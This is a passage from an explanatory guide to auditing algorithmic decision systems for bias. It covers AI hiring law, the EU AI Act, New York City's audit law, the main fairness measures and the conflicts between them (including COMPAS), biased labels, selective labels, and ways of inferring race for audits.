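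Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology considers only job qualifications, it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and its tools don't make hiring decisions. Leaving out protected traits helps to answer a claim of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact, because the remaining data may include proxies for those traits. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Under the rulings so far, a developer may have to defend itself in court even if its contract makes the customer responsible for compliance.

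### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires the providers of these systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed, to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

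Where appropriate, the provider must also state in the system's instructions how well it performs for specific groups. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The Act doesn't name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap.

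Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law classes as sensitive, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are ordinary personal data. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems.

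The same package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses above, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Indirect discrimination law still applies during the delay, so a recruiter in Paris can't wait until December 2027 to check whether its model disadvantages women.

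### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-tested law that requires bias audits. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use hiring software covered by the law must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of choosing them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women exceed the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the women's impact ratio for interviews could be much lower,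 and the published figure wouldn't show it.

The employer also publishes the number of people whose group is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The audit does not cover age or disability, or check whether the score predicts performance at work. The law sets no failing ratio, so the employer could publish 0.67 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

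Few employers have published anything. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't show how many of the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
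- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement

An employer whose recruiters look at both the score and the CV can decide that the score doesn't outweigh everything else and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that uses no tool or one that ignores the law. Researchers have called this null compliance.

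The city did little to find out which employers were which. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's complaint line, three-quarters never reached the right department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work anyway, since a candidate who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

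### What the voluntary standards specify

When a law requires "appropriate" measures, developers have to find out what good practice is, and many turn to technical standards. Three of these standards cover bias, in varying detail.

| Standard | What it covers | What a team does |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency | All AI risks, with fairness as one of several | Assigns responsibility, describes the context, evaluates fairness and bias, documents the results and manages the risks |
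| IEEE 7003 (2024), from an international engineering association | Bias in algorithmic systems generally | Keeps a "bias profile" throughout the system's life, identifies affected people, checks how the data represent them and monitors for change |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), from two international standards bodies | Unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict numbers | Selects and applies methods for treating bias in the data, during training and after it |

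The NIST framework is the most useful of the three for organising responsibilities across a company, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 is the most useful to an engineer who already knows that a model has a problem. IEEE 7003 is closest to the audit plan in the previous section because it requires a continuous record of decisions about bias.

None of these documents sets a maximum acceptable difference between groups. Most fairness laws and standards prescribe a process, and few set a numerical limit. The main exception is the four-fifths rule, a guideline for one field in one country. Readers therefore can't infer the size of the remaining difference from a certificate that a developer followed a standard.

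### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that lawsuits reach few models and reach them late. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, which experts cited by Claims Journal say helps explain why there has been little litigation. Mobley sued in 2023, and three years later the court was still deciding which claims could go forward. A required audit can find a gap before the model has screened thousands of people. It also removes the advantage a company gains by not auditing, since a voluntary audit may produce evidence its opponents can use.

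Opponents argue that a compulsory audit adds cost and encourages companies to produce the required number and stop there. The impact ratio is a poor measure for such an audit because it doesn't account for applicants' qualifications or the model's errors, and an employer can improve it by interviewing more people at random from the disadvantaged group. A published ratio can also mislead applicants into thinking someone has approved the tool. The executive order's objection to racial balancing is stronger against a law with a fixed pass mark than against Local Law 144, which has none.

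New York City let employers decide whether they were covered and then rarely checked. Its experience is weak evidence against compulsory audits in general, but much stronger evidence against that design. A better law would cover any tool that scores or ranks candidates, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. It would also require employers to register these tools, so that inspectors could see which employers lacked an audit.

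## Choosing a fairness measure and a tolerance

Few laws or standards name a fairness measure, so the auditor usually has to choose one. In the formulas below, G is a person's group and R is the score. Ŷ = 1 means the model gives the positive decision, and Y = 1 means the person has the outcome the model is meant to predict.

### Five measures and the people they can harm

| Measure | What must be equal in every group g | Whom it protects |
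|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = g), the selection rate | Groups that would otherwise get fewer benefits or more burdens |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = g), the true positive rate | People who qualify for a benefit |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = g), the false positive rate | People with the same outcome in different groups |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = g), the positive predictive value (PPV) | People whom the model flags |
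| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r | People whose score someone will read as a probability |

Demographic parity is the only one of the five measures that ignores the true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives two objections to it. First, a company could pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other and still pass. This can happen by accident when the company has little training data on the second group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. The invented lender's records contain 20 defaulters in group A and 40 in group B. A lender that knew exactly who would default, but had to refuse 30 people in each group, would turn away 10 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 10 in group B who would default.

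Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. They define equal opportunity for cases where Y = 1 is the outcome that earns the benefit, such as repaying a loan. The invented lender's model predicts default, so for that model equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. It doesn't limit false negatives, so the lender could pass while approving far more loans that borrowers can't repay in one group than in another, leaving those borrowers with debts and damaged credit.

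Equalized odds requires false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, but a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it too. A developer can also meet it by making the model less accurate for the group it serves better. An audit plan can prevent this by setting minimum performance standards for each group as well as a maximum gap between them.

Predictive parity doesn't directly limit how many people without the outcome the model flags. Even a very crude score can be calibrated within groups. Suppose the lender gives everyone in group A a score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, the groups' base rates. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.3, the lender refuses all of group B, including the 60 people who would have repaid. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel argues that calibration is generally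 desirable but gives little guarantee of equitable decisions.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions, regardless of group. For any two people x and x′, the difference between their chances of a positive decision must not exceed d(x, x′), a measure of how much the two people differ for the purpose at hand. Someone has to define d, for example by deciding how many years of experience make up for a missing qualification. Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable measure can be hard to find, and an auditor can't test for individual fairness without one.

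Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Group membership may also have affected the person's address, education and income, so changing only the recorded group and rerunning the algorithm doesn't test this. The auditor needs a causal model of those effects, and can't confirm from the data alone that the causal model is right.

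Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to compare an applicant with the same applicant if only their sex were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a hiring model that favours mathematics graduates. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, so being likely to study the subject may be part of what being male means socially. If so, an auditor can't change an applicant's sex and hold the degree fixed.

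### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. This follows from counting the people in a group of size n with base rate p:

1. The group contains np people with the outcome, and the model flags np × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate.
2. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so there are np × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives.
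3. Dividing by the n(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR).

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it depends on the base rate. Suppose both rates are 0.8 and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
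| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. A developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 0.05 and keep its PPV at 0.8, but its true positive rate would then have to fall to 0.2, so the model would miss 400 of the 500 people with the outcome.

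Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions: people with the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people without it. Call these averages s₁ and s₀. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate:

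p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p

This rearranges to p / (1 − p) = s₀ / (1 − s₁). If both groups have the same s₀ and s₁, they must also have the same base rate. The only exception is a perfect model, where s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so the fraction on the right is undefined. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came from a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged.

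| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

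*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the equation for the false positive rate and used it to explain how both sides could be right. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at cut-offs above the one ProPublica used for "high risk", which critics had said was too low.

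The equation also shows roughly how much the base rates matter. If white defendants had the base rate of Black defendants but kept their own PPV and true positive rate, their false positive rate would rise from 23 to 38 per cent. This rise accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap between the groups. Most of the remainder comes from the higher true positive rate among Black defendants.

The base rates themselves may be unreliable. They are based on arrests, so they depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. ProPublica's dataset also contained an error that inflated the number of people who reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) gives a corrected two-year rate of 36.2 per cent for all defendants, down from 45.1 per cent. The correction changes the base rates and PPVs substantially but has little effect on the false positive and false negative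 rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Reducing several gaps at once

The impossibility results rule out exact equality on all the conditions at once, but a developer can still narrow several gaps. Suppose the lender in the example raises its threshold for refusal. The model now flags 16 people in group A, 12 of them correctly, and 28 people in group B, 22 of them correctly.

| | Before: A and B | Gap | After: A and B | Gap |
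|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75% and 87.5% | 12.5 points | 60% and 55% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 12.5% and 25% | 12.5 points | 5% and 10% | 5 points |
| PPV | 60% and 70% | 10 points | 75% and 79% | 4 points |

All three gaps are now within the lender's tolerance of 5 points. The model classifies 164 of the 200 borrowers correctly, one fewer than before. It wrongly refuses 10 people instead of 25, but it misses 26 defaulters instead of 10, so the lender may lose more money.

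Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the base rates must approach equality or the model must approach perfection. This result does not establish how much flexibility a realistic tolerance gives. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of base rates, error rates and PPVs, in whole percentages, that meet a given tolerance. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. At 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

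They then checked, for each real dataset, whether it was possible to flag a given share of people, with 30 per cent of the flags wrong, and still keep the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs close across groups.

| Dataset | Base rates | Shares flagged for which a solution existed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 20.9%, men 24.2% | All |
| Student performance, Portugal, by parents' education | 16.5% to 25.9% | 5% to 55% |
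| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women 90.1%, men 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| German test, Ukraine | Rural 27.0%, urban 8.6% | None |
| Ukrainian test, Ukraine | Women 4.3%, men 10.7% | None |

The last row shows that even a six-point difference in base rates can rule out a solution when the outcome is rare. Dividing people into finer groups, such as Black women and white men, also tends to widen these differences and make solutions scarcer. Because the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, a solution in the table means that a suitable set of decisions exists, but a model working from the available features might not find it.

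### Are group measures really about fairness?

Some philosophers argue that most group measures don't define fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are randomly assigned a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. A model predicts heads whenever the marked chance is above 0.5.

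If the coins land in line with their chances, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The false positive rate is still 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B. The false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the PPVs are 75 and 60 per cent. The model used the best possible evidence and didn't use room membership, so Hedden concludes that unequal rates can't in themselves amount to unfairness. Of the eleven measures he considers, only calibration within groups holds in this example.

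The main reply is that race and sex, unlike randomly assigned rooms, affect where people live, what they earn and how the police treat them, and those facts become the model's inputs. Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, hold that a model is unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve those predictions without making predictions for others unreasonably worse. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic and that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Auditors can therefore keep measuring gaps, but they have good reason to find out what caused a gap before condemning the model.

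Calibration has critics too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes its defenders' claim that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that an imperfect score can be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for every group a person belongs to. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Loi and Heitz, in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), argue that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so an example from one setting can't establish a general rule.

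Other critics object to what the measures leave out. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues for moving from formal definitions to a "substantive" approach to fairness. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. Equal error rates can't show whether a loan leaves the borrower better off, or whether courts should detain anyone on the basis of a score. But evidence about welfare usually takes longer to collect than error rates, which an auditor can calculate before a model is released.

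### How to choose a measure

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that gives the auditor somewhere to start. People who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. The auditor therefore has to decide what would justify refusing one person and accepting another. In lending it might be whether the person would actually repay, which points towards comparing error rates. Four more practical questions narrow the choice:

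1. **Is the decision a benefit or a burden?** A high-risk label may lead to a longer sentence or to a place in a support programme. Wrongly flagging more Black defendants harms them in the first case, but may help them in the second.
2. **Who bears each error, and how badly?** If the worst mistake is flagging someone wrongly, compare false positive rates. If it is missing someone, compare false negative rates. The same error can also cost one group more, as when poorer defendants can't pay a bail set too high.
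3. **Can the labels be trusted?** Every measure here except demographic parity relies on recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, a model can reproduce the bias and pass, so the auditor should also compare selection rates or look for a better record of the outcome.
4. **What does the law measure?** US hiring guidelines and New York City's audit law use selection rates. An employer that prefers to compare error rates still needs to know its impact ratios.

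Applied to common decisions, these questions might give the following results:

| Decision | Most serious error | Measure to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Refusing someone who would repay | Equal false positive rates |
| Offering tutoring to pupils at risk of failing | Missing a pupil who needs help | Equal false negative rates |
| Choosing applicants to interview, when past performance ratings are unreliable | Overlooking a capable applicant, which the records can't reveal | Demographic parity |
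| Giving a doctor a patient's risk score | Reading the same score as the same risk when it isn't | Calibration within groups |
| Choosing welfare claims to investigate | Investigating an honest claimant | Equal false positive rates or predictive parity |

The last row has two answers because honest claimants can make two different complaints. They can object that they are more likely to be investigated than honest people in another group, or that investigations of their group are more often mistaken. Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for its welfare screening model.

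A team can also use more than one measure. Bell and colleagues describe a school that wants its tutoring programme to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and also to miss an equal share of the pupils who need help in each group. It also helps to know which results are likely to last. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) show in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds can still hold after some changes in base rates that break demographic parity and predictive parity.

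### Setting the tolerance

The most familiar tolerances are an impact ratio of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1 between two rates. The ratio is the four-fifths rule of thumb from the US hiring guidelines. Feldman and co-authors later proposed a formal version of it as a test for classifiers, as Hardt and colleagues describe. The gap of 0.1 is a round number with no comparable legal history. Bell and colleagues think a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be satisfactory, depending on how people will use the model.

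These conventions can give opposite answers:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 0.50, fails | 5 points, passes |
| 90% and 75% | 0.83, passes | 15 points, fails |

The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. In the second row, the refusal rates are 10 and 25 per cent, a ratio of 0.4.

A tolerance is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people. Suppose 40,000 people in group B who would repay apply to the lender each year. If their false positive rate is 5 percentage points higher than group A's, the lender wrongly refuses 2,000 more of them than it would at group A's rate. Managers, regulators and applicants can discuss whether that is acceptable. The same gap would be much harder to defend if each mistake put someone in jail.

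The tolerance also has to suit the amount of data. Ferrara warns that comparing a single estimate with a fixed cut-off leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. The invented lender's original gap in false positive rates was calculated from 80 repayers in group A and 60 in group B, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 26 percentage points. The lender would need many more records to be confident that the true gap exceeds its tolerance.

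## Checking the data, the labels and the group information

Most fairness measures compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, group by group. If the records are wrong or incomplete, an auditor can calculate every rate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The auditor therefore needs to know before testing what the recorded outcome measures, whom the data leave out and how reliable the group information is.

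### When the label measures the wrong thing

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Hospitals don't record how much a patient "needs" extra care, so developers have to choose a substitute. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a commercial algorithm that used medical costs as the label. US health systems used its scores to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

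The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label.

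The researchers then trained three models on the same features, each with a different label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
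| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 per cent. The study's better-known simulation found that the share would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. That simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

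Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors could consider enrolling any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent.

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. New York regulators wrote that the program "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

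Auditors can run the same check elsewhere by finding a second record that is closer to the purpose of the decision and comparing it across groups among people with the same score. This may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing candidate labels on the health-cost case, using data from only 1,024 patients.

### Outcomes known only for some people

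A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects hiring, medical testing, child welfare and financial audits.

Suppose 100 creditworthy people from each of two groups applied for loans, and loan officers approved 90 from group A and 60 from group B. A new model would refuse everyone the officers refused and a tenth of those they approved.

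| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by loan officers | 90 | 60 |
| Of those, refused by the model | 9 | 6 |
| False positive rate among past borrowers | 10% | 10% |
| Refused by both the officers and the model | 10 | 40 |
| False positive rate among all creditworthy applicants | 19% | 46% |

The lender can calculate only the 10 per cent figures, and they show no gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) found a similar effect in real consumer lending data. In that study, testing only on funded loans made disparities look smaller than they were among all applicants and made some models look more accurate.

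One remedy is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does. This model learns from applicants who were accepted, so its predictions can be wrong if loan officers relied on information they did not record. For example, if they approved only the most convincing applicants in group B, the model may overestimate how many of the group's rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender could check this by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though some would default. Otherwise, the auditor should state that the error rates apply only to past borrowers, and should also report selection rates for all applicants, since these don't depend on repayment.

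### Small groups and unreliable records

A group may be in the data but too small to test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap between false positive rates near 20 per cent, an auditor needs about 1,000 people without the outcome in each group. Ferrara calls the range of gaps that an auditor can't detect with a given sample a "no-power zone". This range is widest for groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older Black women. Auditors can calculate the sample size they need before testing, while they can still collect more records.

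Features can also be less accurate for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a health dataset in which family history was underreported to different degrees by race. A model without race as an input underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the half with the higher predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. Collecting more records of the same quality wouldn't have fixed this, so auditors should compare how complete and accurate each important feature is in each group.

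### A balanced sample can still have unfair labels

Hiring models often learn from employers' past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. Amsterdam's welfare screening model raised a similar problem because it learned from past investigations. A common response is to resample the training data, deleting or duplicating examples until every group has the same base rate. This balances the sample but doesn't correct the labels. If an employer overlooked a capable older applicant, that applicant is still labelled unsuitable.

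In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues tested resampling on data from an audit study. In an audit study, which is different from a fairness audit, researchers send employers comparable fictitious applications that differ in a protected attribute. For this one, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19 per cent of the applicants aged about 30 and 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65.

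The team trained models to predict callbacks. They also made a "repaired" set of labels. To do this, they estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the decision, then changed the labels that age had most likely decided until both age groups had equal callback rates. The table shows the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older applicants for one type of model, a random forest. A positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

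| Training data | Labels used for testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Resampled to equal base rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled to equal base rates | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Resampling seemed to have overcorrected in favour of older applicants when measured on the original labels, but the repaired labels showed that the model still favoured younger ones. With a neural network, the remaining gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10 per cent.

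An example from the paper shows why the labels matter. Employers reject 100 people in each age group, and a model selects 30 of the rejected younger people and 20 of the rejected older people, so the groups' false positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose that another 20 younger people got callbacks only because of their age, and that the model selected 15 of them. Counting those 20 as rejections raises the younger group's rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5 per cent. If 20 of the rejected older people deserved callbacks and the model had selected 15 of them, the older group's rate falls to 5 out of 80, or about 6 per cent. Correcting the labels widens the gap to 31 points, although the model's decisions haven't changed.

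The repaired labels are estimates, and nobody knows which fictitious applicants would have done the job well. The method also had an advantage in the last row of the table, because it supplied the labels for both training and testing. The evidence that resampling can hide discrimination is therefore stronger than the evidence for this repair.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Organisations often don't know the race or ethnicity of the people they assess. US lenders must collect it for mortgages but generally may not for other loans. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to correct bias, under strict conditions. Auditors have three main ways to get the information:

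| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A voluntary question, with answers kept away from decision-makers | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Linkage | Another organisation's records and permission to match them | Some people can't be matched, and matching creates a sensitive dataset |
| Inference | Names, addresses and population statistics | Errors may be related to the outcome |

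Self-report is usually the best source of group information if enough people answer. Only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). The company judged this sample too small and too self-selected to represent the rest.

Linkage lets a trusted third party match one organisation's decisions to another's group records and return only the totals for each group. Airbnb uses an outside partner this way to measure differences in booking acceptance, although the partner's information on race is an estimate.

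Auditors should report how many people have no group label, whichever method they use. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows that missing labels can change both the measured disparity and the recommended fix. It advises comparing these changes with the ordinary variation between repeated audits on complete data.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

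The usual method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables to estimate the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

P(r ∣ s, g) = P(r ∣ s) × P(g ∣ r) / Σ [P(r′ ∣ s) × P(g ∣ r′)]

P(r ∣ s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g ∣ r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area, which is not the same as the group's share of the area's residents. The sum at the bottom covers every group r′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With invented figures for one person:

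| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| Black | 0.40 | 20 | 8.0 | 84.2% |
| Other | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.3% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is more likely to be white, but the address reverses this.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another or when the groups are broad. For example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census also undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many rarer minority names. Few other countries have suitable tables.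 *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes using lists of names associated with each group instead.

### How inference errors change the measured gap

Auditors can assign each person to their most likely group, or split each person across groups, for example by counting someone as 0.84 of a Black applicant and 0.11 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how the first method can exaggerate a gap. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first row below is the paper's example, and the second applies a different lending policy to the same people.

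| Who gets a loan | True gap in approval rates | Most likely group | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Everyone in group A, nobody in group B | 100 points | 40 points | 16 points |

In the first row, assigning people to the most likely group counts the 30 approved members of B as A and the 30 refused members of A as B. Fractional counting gives the right answer because the neighbourhood fully determines the decision. In the second row, the lender discriminates between neighbours, so both methods mix approved and refused people in each estimated group and understate the gap.

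Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, using location alone to estimate race. Assigning each person to one group generally overstated the gaps, while fractional counting understated them. Among North Carolina voters, Black people were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white people to be registered Democrats, but a standard BISG estimate put the gap at 24.1 points. McCartan and colleagues developed a correction that raised the estimate to 48.5 points. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, so it isn't suitable when employers or lenders may be reacting to the names themselves.

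These errors matter in enforcement. In 2013 the CFPB used BISG to look for racial disparities in car loans, and its estimates supported a $98 million fine against one lender. Critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough for that. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that even a proxy with high overall accuracy can distort an audit of insurance prices. Auditors who have to use BISG should report results from more than one method and, if some people have reported their race, compare the estimates with those people's answers.

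### The privacy objection

Records of race or ethnicity can leak, and an organisation can later use them to discriminate. Even published totals may reveal information about individuals. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that these harms fall hardest on the people the audit is supposed to protect. Inferring race or ethnicity can also mislabel people who never agreed to be labelled.

The main reply is that without group information, an organisation can't find out whether its model discriminates. An audit also needs only group totals. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defends estimating these totals but not labelling individuals.

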